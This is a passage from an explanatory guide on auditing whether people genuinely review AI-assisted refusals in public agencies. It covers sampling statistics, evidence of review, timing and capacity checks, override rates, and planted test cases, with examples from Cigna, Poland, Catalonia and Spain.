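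(500 − n)/500 × (499 − n)/499 × (498 − n)/498 × (497 − n)/497 × (496 − n)/496

For n = 225, the chance of missing all five unreviewed decisions is just under 5%, so 225 cases are enough to detect a 1% failure rate. The general formula comes from the hypergeometric distribution. For d unreviewed decisions among N, it multiplies d fractions instead of five, starting with (N − n)/N.

The International Plant Protection Convention (IPPC), a treaty on plant pests, publishes ready-made sample sizes for inspectors who check cargo. Although IPPC's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016) is about fruit and timber, the numbers apply to case files as well. They show that the required sample hardly grows once the population is large. To detect a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence takes 258 cases out of 1,000, 294 out of 10,000 and 298 out of 200,000 or more. (Again, the difference from 299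 is rounding.)

Checking a fixed percentage therefore gives samples that are too small in small offices and needlessly large in big ones. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* suggests that organisations audit decision logs at a defined sample rate, "e.g., 10% of the total". The table compares a 10% sample with the IPPC's numbers when 1% of decisions had no review.

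| Decisions | Unreviewed (1%) | 10% sample | Chance that the 10% sample misses them all | Cases needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 90% | 95 |
| 500 | 5 | 50 | 59% | 225 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 35% | 258 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | less than 0.01% | 294 |
| 500,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 | practically zero | 298 |

An auditor who samples 10% of decisions has a 95% chance of finding at least one unreviewed decision if there are about 29 of them, whatever the size of the population. Those 29 would be nearly 6% of the decisions in an office with 500, but about 0.006% in an agency with 500,000. Few audits need that much precision, and achieving it would mean reading 50,000 files.

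The EDPS gives a 10% sample only as an example, in a self-assessment checklist for EU institutions that it says is not a formal compliance tool. It rightly advises including both positive and negative outcomes in the sample. But an outside auditor should base the sample size on the failure rate they need to detect. In an office with only 100 decisions, checking them all is simpler.

### Testing a claim below 100%

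Some agencies claim only partial review, for example that people review at least 95% of refusals. One unreviewed refusal doesn't disprove such a claim, so the auditor has to decide in advance how many would.

If exactly 5% of refusals had no review, the auditor would expect to find about 15 unreviewed refusals in a sample of 299. The sample would contain 8 or fewer only 3.5% of the time, and 22 or more only 4.7% of the time. The auditor's count can therefore fall into three ranges: 8 or fewer, 9 to 21, and 22 or more.

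| Unreviewed refusals among 299 | What the auditor can say about a claim of at least 95% |
|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | The sample supports the claim with 95% confidence |
| 9 to 21 | The sample does not settle the question |
| 22 or more | The sample refutes the claim with 95% confidence |

The middle range, where the result neither supports nor refutes the claim, is wide. An agency that actually reviews 96% of its refusals would probably fall in it, with about 12 failures, and only a larger sample could settle the matter. Smaller samples make the problem worse. With 59 cases, the claim is supported only if there are no failures and refuted only if there are at least 7.

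GAO has a similar table for testing whether staff follow a control, with a tolerable failure rate of 5%. The auditor can accept the control if there are no failures in a sample of 45 cases, one in a sample of 78, two in 105, three in 132 or four in 158. These sizes give 90% confidence, which GAO considers sufficient for controls because financial auditors usually get further evidence from other tests. Someone who audits only a review claim may have no such evidence and should use 95% confidence.

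GAO's auditors treat a control as ineffective if the number of failures exceeds the number in the table. This is a cautious rule for deciding whether to rely on the control, so two failures in 45 cases would not prove that the agency's review rate is below 95%.

Even if an agency truthfully claims that people review 95% of its decisions, the other 5% could all come from one office, where applicants may get no human review at all.

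### Offices, caseworkers and dates

To avoid missing such an office, the auditor can divide the decisions into groups, called strata, and draw random cases from every group. Decisions can usefully be grouped by office, caseworker, outcome and date. Grouping by outcome matters if the agency reviews refusals more carefully than low awards. Grouping by date ensures that the sample includes any week when half the staff were on holiday or the review queue stopped working. According to the IPPC, stratified sampling almost always improves detection. Stevenson says it gives more precise estimates when cases within a group are similar and the groups differ.

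The fictional agency's 12 caseworkers have equal caseloads. If one skips 5% of her reviews and the others skip none, only 0.4% of all refusals go unreviewed, and a random sample of 299 refusals has a 29% chance of missing the problem. A sample of 59 from her refusals alone would have a 5% chance of missing it, but the auditor doesn't know in advance which caseworker to check. Sampling 59 refusals from each of the 12 means checking 708, which is worth doing if the auditor needs a separate conclusion about each caseworker.

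GAO similarly lets auditors decide whether to treat an agency's sites as one population, which they may do if the controls at each site are parts of one overall system. Relevant factors include how uniform the controls are, whether local managers can change them, how closely headquarters supervises the sites and whether anyone needs a conclusion about each site. If the sites are separate populations, each needs its own full sample.

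If the auditor samples a larger share of cases from some groups than others, the overall failure rate has to weight each group's result by its size. Suppose an agency has two offices, one with 30,000 refusals and the other with 10,000, and the auditor checks 150 from each. The large office has no failures and the small one has 15, a rate of 10%. The small office made a quarter of the agency's refusals, so the estimated overall rate is 2.5%. Pooling the samples without weighting would give 15 failures in 300, or 5%.

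Clustering means drawing cases from only some of the offices, usually to save travel when files are on paper. The auditor might visit 12 randomly chosen offices and read about 25 files in each. These roughly 300 files are less informative than the same number drawn from all offices, because files from one office tend to be alike. If a manager has told staff to skip reviews, the auditor will learn this from the first few files, and the next 20 will add little.

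Stevenson gives a formula for this loss, called the design effect:

D = 1 + (b − 1) × ρ

Here b is the number of cases per office and ρ (rho) is the intracluster correlation, the share of total variation that lies between offices. It is 0 if cases from one office are no more alike than cases from different offices, and 1 if every case in an office has the same result. With 25 cases per office and a correlation of 0.1, D is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the 299 clustered cases are worth about 299 / 3.4 = 88 independent ones. If all 299 had a review, the auditor could only rule out a failure rate above about 3.4%, instead of 1%.

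To match the strength of 299 independent cases, the auditor would need about 1,017 cases from 41 offices. Taking fewer cases from each office is more efficient. With 5 cases per office, D falls to 1.4, and 420 cases from 84 offices are enough.

The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption. Stevenson says that typical values for non-communicable diseases are between 0 and 0.05, and that values above 0.4 are uncommon. In his example of a survey of donated cooking stoves, the correlation within villages is 0.2. With 75 households in each village, D is 15.8, so visiting all 75 gives about as much information as visiting 5 independent households. Review habits might be as strongly correlated within offices as stove use is within villages, because staff share a manager and a workload. An auditor can estimate the correlation from a pilot in a few offices before fixing the sample. If the files are digital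 and no travel is needed, the auditor has little reason to cluster the sample.

### Drawing the sample

The auditor should draw the sample after the audit period ends, because staff who know in advance which cases will be checked can review those with special care. The sample should come from a list that the agency can no longer change, so the auditor should copy the register and the review records on the day the period closes. The copies also make later alterations easier to detect.

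The auditor, not the agency, should choose the cases, using random numbers. A manager who picks files "at random" from a cabinet may avoid thick or untidy ones without noticing. The IPPC calls this haphazard sampling and warns that unconscious bias makes it impossible to know how representative the sample is. Taking every hundredth case from a random starting point usually works, but it can produce an unrepresentative sample if the list has a pattern. For example, if cases are listed in time order and every hundredth one falls early in a shift, the sample will miss cases reviewed late in the shift, when reviewers may be tired.

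Auditors sometimes have good reason to pick cases deliberately, for example if a whistleblower has named an office where nobody reads the files. This can be the quickest way to find a failure, and one confirmed failure disproves a claim that every decision was reviewed, however the auditor found it. But the share of failures among these cases can't be used to estimate the failure rate for the whole agency, so the auditor should keep them separate from the random sample.

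An auditor shouldn't draw a second sample in the hope of a better result. Suppose 5% of an agency's refusals had no review. A sample of 59 has about a 5% chance of including none of them, but if the agency can ask for three separate samples and rely on the best, the chance rises to about 14%. The IPPC calls repeating a sample to get a different result "unacceptable" and allows it only for technical reasons, such as a mistake in the method. GAO tells auditors who find too many failures to consult a sampling specialist before adding cases, and not to judge the enlarged sample by the ordinary tables.

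A written plan makes such changes visible. The inspector general of the US housing department, HUD OIG (2011), requires its auditors to document the objective of the test, what counts as an exception, the population, the sampling unit, the confidence level, the sample size and the results. For a review claim, the definition of an exception needs the most care. Two auditors can apply "no review by a named caseworker before the refusal took effect" in the same way, but not "inadequate review". The auditor should also keep the random numbers so that someone else can draw the same sample.

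### Missing files and imperfect checks

Agencies can't always produce every file in a sample. Suppose the fictional agency finds 290 of the 299 files, and all 290 contain a good review. If the auditor ignores the other nine, the agency gets a perfect score, even though those files may be missing because nobody worked on them properly. Ignoring missing files would also give an agency a reason to lose the bad ones.

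When a sampled item is missing, GAO tells auditors to look for other suitable evidence and, if there is none, to count the item as a failure. It also asks them to consider whether the reason for a missing file points to fraud. If nine of 299 sampled refusals fail, the failure rate is 3.0%, with an upper 95% confidence limit of just over 5%. But a missing file doesn't prove that nobody reviewed the case, so auditors can fairly conclude only that the agency has shown reviews for 290 of the refusals and has not substantiated its claim about the other nine.

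The auditor can replace a sampled case with another random one if it never belonged in the population. If an applicant withdrew before the agency decided, for instance, there was no refusal for anyone to review. GAO's example is a properly voided cheque in a test of whether staff authorised payments.

The auditor can also make mistakes, such as accepting a convincing note about a review that never took place. The IPPC warns inspectors not to assume that they will spot every infested item, and uses 80% as an example of a realistic detection rate. If an auditor recognises only 80% of unreviewed cases, a true failure rate of 1% will look like 0.8%. Using 0.008 instead of 0.01 in the formula raises the sample from 299 to 373. An auditor who has checked 299 cases and found no failures can rule out only a rate above about 1.25%.

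The effect is larger in small populations, because the auditor may find only one or two of the unreviewed cases and then misjudge them. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the "clean trade" of aquatic animals*, a paper on screening animals such as salamanders for infection, gives a version of the hypergeometric formula for imperfect tests. By that formula, an auditor who samples 225 files from the office with 5 unreviewed refusals among 500 would miss all five about 11% of the time, instead of 5% with perfect checks. The auditor can estimate the detection rate by giving the checkers some files already known to have had no review.

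An auditor can also wrongly record a failure when a careful review left no trace in the file. *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection by combining transmission model predictions* gives a formula that accounts for both this error and missed failures. The probability that a random case looks like a failure is p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp), where p is the share of cases that were not reviewed, Se is the share of unreviewed cases that the check catches, and Sp is the share of reviewed cases that it correctly passes. If an agency reviewed every refusal but the check wrongly fails 1% of them, the auditor will find about three apparent failures in a sample of 299. Since a single real failure would disprove the agency's claim, the auditor should look for other evidence of review in each of those cases before reporting a failure.

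## What evidence shows that a person examined a case?

For each sampled case, the auditor has to decide whether a review took place. Usually no outsider watched the caseworker at work, so the auditor has to rely on the traces the review left. A good record contains enough detail for an outsider to reconstruct the review and check parts of it against other sources.

### What a review record contains

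The case number ties the review to one decision. The reviewer's identity, taken from a login that only one person uses, lets the auditor look up their training and authority. The record should preserve the AI output as the caseworker saw it, along with the system version, because an updated model might give a different answer on the same file. It should also list the documents the caseworker opened, the start and end times, the decision and the reason for it. To confirm that the review came first, the auditor also needs the time of the notice, and the time the refusal took effect if that was earlier.

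Suppose the fictional agency refused two disability claims on the same morning.

| Field | Complete record | Approval click |
|---|---|---|
| Case number | 118306 | 118307 |
| Reviewer | Caseworker 7, personal login | Caseworker 7, personal login |
| AI output | "Refuse", with the summary shown on screen | "Refuse" |
| AI version | 3.2 | Blank |
| Documents opened | Claim form, family doctor's letter, physiotherapist's report | Blank |
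| Start and end | 10:14 to 10:26 | Blank; approved at 10:27 |
| Decision | Refusal confirmed | Refusal confirmed |
| Reason | "Physiotherapist, page 3: walks 200 metres unaided since surgery. The rule requires difficulty within 50 metres." | "Agree with recommendation" |
| Notice sent | 16:00 | 16:00 |

The auditor can test almost every line of the first record. The staff rota should show caseworker 7 at work that morning, and page 3 of the physiotherapist's report should contain the sentence about 200 metres. If the AI's summary mentioned only the family doctor's letter, the caseworker must have found the decisive fact elsewhere, most likely in the report. The review ended more than five hours before the notice went out, so the caseworker could still have changed the result by reaching a different answer.

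The second record proves only that someone used caseworker 7's account to approve a refusal at 10:27. The auditor should look for evidence that someone read the case carefully, such as handwritten notes or entries in the document store's log. If the same account approved 40 other refusals in the same minute, it is hard to believe that anyone did.

A log can satisfy a legal or technical standard and still look much like the second record. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026) describes a tool for finding breaches of the EU's AI Act. The tool checks logs for the AI system's identity, a timestamp, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's identity, any risk flags and a link to the system version. The list does not include the caseworker's reason or the documents opened. A security standard from OWASP, quoted in *Agentic process evidence* (2026), similarly calls for the approver's identity, the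 time, the details of the action and the outcome.

The AI Act treats logging and human oversight as separate duties. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log may meet part of the logging duty but be useless as evidence of human oversight. The EU has adopted a delay to both duties, and *Agentic process evidence* reports that they apply to high-risk uses such as benefits from 2 December 2027. The Act's minimum retention period for logs is only six months, so an auditor should ask the agency early to preserve them.

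### What each kind of evidence can prove

Evidence is stronger the closer it comes to one person's examination of one file. The table runs roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | The agency told staff to review cases | Whether they did |
| Attestation, a signed statement that reviews took place | Someone took responsibility for the statement | Whether the signer knew it was true |
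| Status field, such as "reviewed" | The system holds an entry for this case | Whether a person or software made the entry |
| Login record | Someone used the caseworker's account that day | Which files, if any, they read |
| Screen activity | The account opened certain documents for a certain time | Whether anyone read and understood them |
| Case-specific reason | The writer had facts from this file | Whether the caseworker or the AI wrote it |
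| Direct observation | How a caseworker examined the cases the auditor watched | How the same person works unobserved, or worked last month |
| Interview about a sampled case | The caseworker can explain this decision | Whether the explanation dates from the review or from rereading the file |

Agencies tend to offer the evidence at the top of the table, as Uber did in Amsterdam, because it takes little effort to produce and covers every case at once.

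The last two kinds are the strongest, but they have practical limits. An auditor can't observe a review that has already happened, and caseworkers tend to take more care when they know someone is watching. Interviews work best within days of the decision, since a caseworker who handles 160 refusals a day will soon forget most of them. Before handing over the file, the auditor can ask the caseworker how they reached the decision, and then compare the answer with the log.

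Records from two different systems are stronger evidence together than either is alone. Suppose the written reason cites the physiotherapist's report, and the document store's log shows that caseworker 7 opened that report at 10:19. If no review happened, both records would have to be misleading. If the log shows that the caseworker's account never opened the report, the auditor should ask where the cited information came from. The caseworker may have had a paper copy or may have copied the AI's summary.

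An agency can also design its software to produce better evidence. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about AI that writes and tests software, recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. In a benefits office, the system could hide its recommendation until the caseworker enters a provisional decision. The auditor would then have a record of a decision that the caseworker could not have copied from the system's recommendation.

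### How long did the review take?

Agencies often know how long a case took from start to finish, but most of that time is waiting. Suppose an application arrives at 9:00 on Monday and the agency refuses it at 16:00 on Thursday. The elapsed processing time is 79 hours, but the software may have run for 20 seconds and the caseworker may have spent three minutes on the file, which sat in a queue the rest of the time. If an agency says it considers each application for an average of three days, most of that average may be time in the queue.

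To measure how long a caseworker spent reviewing a case, the auditor needs to know when the caseworker opened and closed the file. These times can make the review seem longer or shorter than it was, even if nobody has falsified them.

A file left open on an idle screen makes a review look longer than it was. A caseworker who opens a file at 12:10, goes to lunch and closes it at 13:05 appears to have spent 55 minutes on it. The auditor could stop counting after two minutes without scrolling or typing, but would then miss some of the time a caseworker spends reading a dense page. It is safer to report both active time, as a low estimate of the time spent at the screen, and open time, as a high one.

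System logs understate review time when caseworkers do part of the review outside the system. A caseworker may phone the applicant's doctor or read a paper file for 20 minutes, then spend 30 seconds entering the result. Phone records and file notes can show some of the time the system missed.

Opening files in batches can badly distort logged review times. If a caseworker opens 50 files at 9:00 and closes them all at 9:50, the log shows 50 reviews of 50 minutes each. The auditor should count overlapping time only once, which leaves an average of one minute per file.

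Some cases need little time. If a benefit is open only to people over 66 and the applicant is 41, a caseworker can check the date of birth in well under a minute. A short review is therefore only a reason to look at the file, and the auditor should compare the review with those of similar cases.

The average review time can be several minutes even when most reviews take seconds. If a caseworker spends ten seconds on each of 90 files and an hour on each of ten, the mean is just over six minutes but the median is ten seconds. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* uses the median as its indicator of whether reviewers have enough time.

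### The capacity check

An auditor can test whether a review claim is even possible without timing a single case. The fictional agency's 12 caseworkers have six productive hours a day for 20 days a month:

12 × 6 × 60 × 20 = 86,400 minutes

86,400 / 40,000 refusals = 2.16 minutes per refusal

If the caseworkers do nothing else all month, they have about two minutes and ten seconds per file to open it, read the evidence, weigh the AI's output and write a reason.

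*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), on reviewing AI output in fields where mistakes have serious consequences, gives a general condition: staff can properly review every output that needs it only if V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of those outputs, L is the time one proper review takes, and C is the reviewers' available time. If V × L is larger than C, they can properly review at most a fraction C / (V × L) of the outputs.

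The auditor could estimate L by watching qualified caseworkers read 30 randomly chosen refusals at their own pace. Suppose the quickest proper review takes four minutes and the average is nine.

| Time per review | Refusals the staff could review in a month | Share of all 40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.16 minutes (needed to review them all) | 40,000 | 100% |
| 4 minutes (quickest observed) | 21,600 | 54% |
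| 9 minutes (average observed) | 9,600 | 24% |

The true review rate is at most 54%. Staff could have reviewed an estimated 24% of the files if they took an ordinary mix, but they could have reviewed more by choosing only the short ones.

The register contains timely entries by named caseworkers for 25,200 refusals, or 63%. The staff could have reviewed only 21,600 at four minutes each, so at least 3,600 of those entries can't reflect a proper review, though the auditor doesn't yet know which ones.

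Some refusals may take less than four minutes, even though none of the 30 observed cases did. On average, about one refusal in 31 would be quicker than the quickest of 30 random ones, or about 1,290 of the 40,000. Even if those took no time, the limit would rise only to about 57%.

The auditor should calculate a separate limit for each type of case, because a single limit can be misleading if the cases vary a lot. Suppose instead that 30,000 of the refusals depend on a simple rule and need at least one minute each, while 10,000 depend on medical evidence and need at least eight. Reviewing them all would take at least 110,000 minutes. In the 86,400 minutes available, the staff could review every simple case and 7,050 of the medical ones, so the overall limit is 92.6%. Even at that limit, at least 2,950 people with medical evidence would have had no proper review.

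Auditors also need to check the figure for available time against payroll, leave and overtime records. If the caseworkers spend half their day on the phone or on approvals, the 54% falls to 27%. If supervisors or temporary staff also review cases, the percentage rises. An agency that passes the check has shown only that its staff had time for the reviews.

Rushed reviews can also make an AI system look better than it is. Suppose 2,000 of the 40,000 refusals (5%) are wrong. If caseworkers have enough time to catch 60% of these errors, they find 1,200 and miss 800. If they have to hurry and catch only 30%, they find 600 and miss 1,400. A manager who looks only at the errors caught would think that the system had improved.

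### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

A well-known figure for time per case comes from Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. Cigna is a private company and the figures date from 2022, but a qualified person signed its denials, as at many public bodies. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum investigated a Cigna process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software compares the test or treatment on a bill with the patient's diagnosis. If the two don't match Cigna's list, the claim goes to a company doctor, known as a medical director, for denial. Former employees said the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

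Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. ProPublica explained in a follow-up article that the figure came from internal spreadsheets tracking the doctors' speed. Neither article explains how Cigna timed them, so the 1.2 seconds may be the time spent on whole batches divided by the number of claims. One former Cigna doctor described an even faster rate: "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

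The capacity check supports the general finding without relying on Cigna's timings. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the two months. If she had done nothing else for eight hours a day over 40 days, she would have had less than ten seconds for each. Her signature was on a letter refusing to pay for a patient's $350 vitamin D test. An outside doctor later read his medical record and found the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid.

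Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say PxDx lets doctors reject claims without examining them. In a press release that July, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a way to speed up payments for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. Cigna says on a separate fact page that PxDx covers about 50 tests and treatments, involves no AI or algorithms, and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. It says medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match, after the patient has had the treatment.

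The 94% figure doesn't address the criticism, because the 1.2-second figure covered only denials. The page doesn't give the length of a medical director's review. ProPublica listed four objections that Cigna raised after publication, none of which disputed the 1.2 seconds. Later, in its answer to a patients' lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied the whole paragraph of the complaint that contained the figure, but admitted using PxDx to determine whether some services were medically necessary.

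The patients in that case, filed in July 2023, had insurance plans that promised a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it kept this promise because doctors used the system. In the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the judge rejected that argument, holding that the plan's plain language does not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". At that stage he had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so the ruling doesn't confirm the 1.2-second figure.

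Three of the patients lost their claims about PxDx because they had no evidence to counter a Cigna medical officer's statement that every PxDx denial produces its own letter and that no such letters existed for them. People who receive a refusal often can't tell which process produced it, so an auditor should ask the agency for a record that identifies the process in each case.

The lawsuit had not reached trial by August 2026. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages and the two sides were still questioning witnesses. They asked the court to give the two remaining plaintiffs until 29 October to file their request to represent other patients. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

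### Does timing reviews harm the staff?

Caseworkers can reasonably object to software that records their screens and every pause. The recordings may reveal private messages or a health problem that requires frequent breaks. Being recorded may also change how they work. A caseworker can leave each file open for four minutes if managers expect at least that long, or stop reading sooner if they reward speed.

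Cigna's record supports the objection. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, report that the company tracked every minute its doctors spent deciding whether to pay for care. One doctor, Debby Day, said her bosses cared more about speed than accuracy and that the way to meet her targets was to deny payment. She had been catching mistakes in files, such as one where a nurse had listed a newborn's mother as the patient. By her account, Cigna put her on a performance plan and told her to work faster. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, also warn that productivity targets can reward staff for accepting AI output quickly.

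Much of the danger comes from turning the measurements into targets, which an audit doesn't have to do. The auditor can treat a short review time as a reason to open the file, then judge the review on everything in it. A reviewer can't produce a correct, specific reason for the decision just by leaving the file open. Planted cases, which contain a known error, are also harder to pass that way.

An audit can also collect much less than workplace monitoring software does. The auditor needs to know who opened which document and when, but not what they typed or where they moved the mouse. A sample of 299 refusals, spread evenly over 12 caseworkers, includes about 25 files from each. The auditor can replace names with codes in the working papers, withhold individual times from line managers, and delete those times when the audit ends. Someone independent has to hold the key to the codes, because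 a review event requires an identifiable person. In an office with three caseworkers, codes will do little to hide who is who, and the auditor may have to report only the office's total.

The capacity check is a sensible first step because it needs no individual monitoring, only staff numbers, working hours, case counts and some reading times from volunteers. If it shows that the agency gave caseworkers two minutes for a case that takes nine to review, it also protects them from blame for work they didn't have time to do.

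## How can an auditor tell careful review from routine approval?

A caseworker can spend several minutes on a file and still accept whatever the software recommends. To find out how often this happens, auditors usually start with the override rate, the share of reviewed cases in which the reviewer departs from the system's output. The rate is easy to calculate if the agency keeps good records. The EDPS lists it among possible performance measures for human oversight. In *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, the British regulator ICO expects organisations to log every override and the reason for it.

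A very low override rate looks like routine approval. Critics of automated public services often cite such rates from Poland, Catalonia and Spain, but the published figures are old or imprecise.

### Override rates in Poland, Catalonia and Spain

From May 2014 to June 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could override the computer's result, but according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics indicated that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. The article doesn't give the period or the number of cases these statistics cover. It says that clerks mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and also feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned an override.

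The Polish figure probably leaves out some disagreement. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that staff also worked around the system without openly correcting it. On the questionnaire, clerks had to match each person's answer about what was keeping them out of work to one of 22 options. A clerk who wanted a different profile could have chosen a different option, and the system would then have recorded that the clerk agreed with the result.

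Poland stopped assigning profiles to unemployed people on 15 June 2019, a year after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled against some of the rules. Flaszyńska (2020) explains in *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* that job centres kept a revised version of the questionnaire as an optional aid but no longer have to calculate a score.

Catalan prisons use RisCanvi to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, be violent in prison, self-harm or break the terms of leave. About 100 of the 750 staff who work with it are validators, who decide whether the risk level fits the information their colleagues entered. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* quotes a justice department official who says that the algorithm matches the validators' decision "in 95% of cases, if not more". That implies an override rate of 5% or less, but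 it is one official's estimate, given without a period or number of cases.

The estimate also excludes prisoners whom nobody had assessed. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time. An audit published in 2024 found "substantial deficiencies" in RisCanvi's reliability, according to Desmarais's *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has 'substantial deficiencies,' audit finds* (2024). The Catalan government planned to update the algorithm in 2025. It was still in use in July 2026, when Martínez Cristóbal published *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano* (2026).

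In Spain, police use VioGén to assess women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer enters the woman's answers to a questionnaire, and the software scores her risk of further violence, which helps determine the protection she gets. Many publications say that officers leave about 95% of the scores unchanged, but several rely on the same evidence, published in 2014. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) took the figure from a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* also attributes it to a 2014 study. Martínez Cristóbal's 2026 article says that officers change about 5% of scores and cites Eticas. A New York Times investigation, carried in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), attributes the 95% to officials but doesn't say what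 period it covers.

Eticas also writes in one passage that 95% of *officers* chose not to alter the score. That is different from 95% of scores being left unchanged, since every officer might change one score in 20. According to Martínez Cristóbal, officers may raise a VioGén score but not lower it, so the override rate can't include cases in which an officer thought the score was too high.

The 2014 figure applies to the old version of the software, which the Spanish government announced it was replacing with VioGén 2 in January 2025. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that police now have to enter more information and that the software can no longer classify a woman as facing no risk.

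| System | Published override rate | Period and number of cases | Basis for the figure | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish profiling of unemployed people | Just under 1% | "Early statistics"; number not given | Statistics cited by AlgorithmWatch | Abolished in June 2019 |
| RisCanvi, Catalonia | 5% or less | Not given | An official's estimate | In use in July 2026 |
| VioGén, Spain | About 5% | 2014 or earlier; number not given | A 2014 study, and later statements by officials | Replaced by VioGén 2 in 2025 |

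### Why an override rate settles little

Even an exact, recent override rate wouldn't show how careful the reviewers are, because it also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Let e be the share of cases in which the AI errs, d the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and f the share of correct outputs that they wrongly override. Then:

override rate = ed + (1 − e)f

Suppose an agency's software recommends 40,000 refusals a month and caseworkers review all of them. If 5% of the recommendations are wrong, and caseworkers override 80% of the wrong ones and 1% of the correct ones, the override rate is 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 4.95%. The table compares this with three other possibilities.

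| AI and reviewers | e | d | f | Override rate | Wrong refusals left each month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor AI, careful reviewers | 5% | 80% | 1% | 4.95% | 400 |
| Poor AI, careless reviewers | 5% | 10% | 1% | 1.45% | 1,800 |
| Good AI, careful reviewers | 1% | 80% | 1% | 1.79% | 80 |
| Poor AI, reviewers who override at random | 5% | 4.95% | 4.95% | 4.95% | 1,901 |

Careful reviewers of a good system can thus have nearly the same override rate as careless reviewers of a poor one. Staff could also meet a manager's demand for a rate near 5% by changing one file in 20 without reading any.

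The override rate becomes more useful once the auditor has an independent estimate of the AI's error rate. Each error that reviewers catch leads to an override, so the share of errors they catch is at most the override rate divided by the AI's error rate. If the AI errs in 5% of cases and reviewers override 1.45% of cases, they catch at most 29% of the errors.

By the same reasoning, Polish clerks who overrode fewer than 1% of results could have caught 80% of the errors only if the system was wrong in less than 1.25% of cases. It was probably wrong more often than that. According to Flaszyńska, Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that in most of the job centres it inspected, unemployed people had trouble understanding some of the questions, which could have put them in the wrong profile.

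The auditor should also compare how much work it takes to agree with the AI and to disagree with it. Martínez Cristóbal writes that a police officer who changed a VioGén score had to write an extra report to justify it, and that officials who depart from an algorithm expect to take the blame alone if something goes wrong. The ICO's advice to log the reasons for overrides could also make disagreeing more work than agreeing if an agency asks for no reason when staff agree. Requiring a short reason in both cases would remove that difference.

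### Planted cases

A planted case is a test case with a known error that the auditor puts among real cases to see whether the reviewer notices it. Airports have long used this method to test X-ray screeners. Software inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener catches it. If the screener raises the alarm, the software reveals the test and removes the picture, and the screener checks the bag again.

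Regulators have suggested similar tests for automated decisions. The EDPS's checklist includes regular "anomaly injections", with a record of how accurately and quickly staff respond. The ICO's toolkit lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an optional way to check that a reviewer's input is meaningful. Neither document explains how to build the test cases.

In a benefits agency, the auditor could take closed files, rewrite them to describe invented people, and attach a wrong recommendation to each. For example, the software might appear to recommend refusal because an applicant can walk 200 metres, when the physiotherapist's report says 20. Experienced caseworkers who haven't seen the recommendation should first confirm that the correct answer is clear. The auditor then releases the files into the ordinary queue over several weeks, assigning them to caseworkers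 at random. A caseworker has caught the error if, before the notice is due to go out, they change the outcome or refer the case to someone who can.

The auditor should also plant some files with correct recommendations. Otherwise a caseworker who rejected every recommendation would get a perfect score.

Suppose the caseworkers catch 45 of 60 planted errors. The estimate of d is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 84%. To narrow the interval to about five percentage points either way, the auditor would need nearly 290 planted errors. Sixty errors are also too few to judge individual caseworkers. If 12 caseworkers get five each, the interval for one who catches four is about 38% to 96%.

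The result also depends on which errors the auditor plants. Suppose 30 of the 60 planted errors were obvious, such as a wrong date of birth, and 30 were subtle, such as a misread medical report. If caseworkers caught 28 of the obvious errors and 17 of the subtle ones, they caught 45 in total, or 75%. But if 80% of the AI's real errors are subtle, the expected detection rate in ordinary work is only 64%. The auditor can base the mix of planted errors on those found in appeals and blind re-reviews, though appeals reveal only the errors that applicants contested.

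Caseworkers may recognise a planted file because the letters look odd or the applicant has no history with the agency, and they may then warn each other. Planting too many errors can also make staff more alert than usual, because people spot common targets more easily than rare ones. All of these make review look more careful than it is. After the test, the auditor can ask caseworkers which files they suspected and analyse those separately.

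The agency must ensure that a planted case can't affect a real person. It should use invented identities, block payments and notices for those case numbers, and remove the cases from its statistics and from any data used to retrain the AI. The EDPS recommends injecting anomalies only when this won't affect individuals or harm the operators' performance. In an overloaded office, 60 extra files at nine minutes each would take nine hours away from real applicants, so the agency should add staff time for the test.

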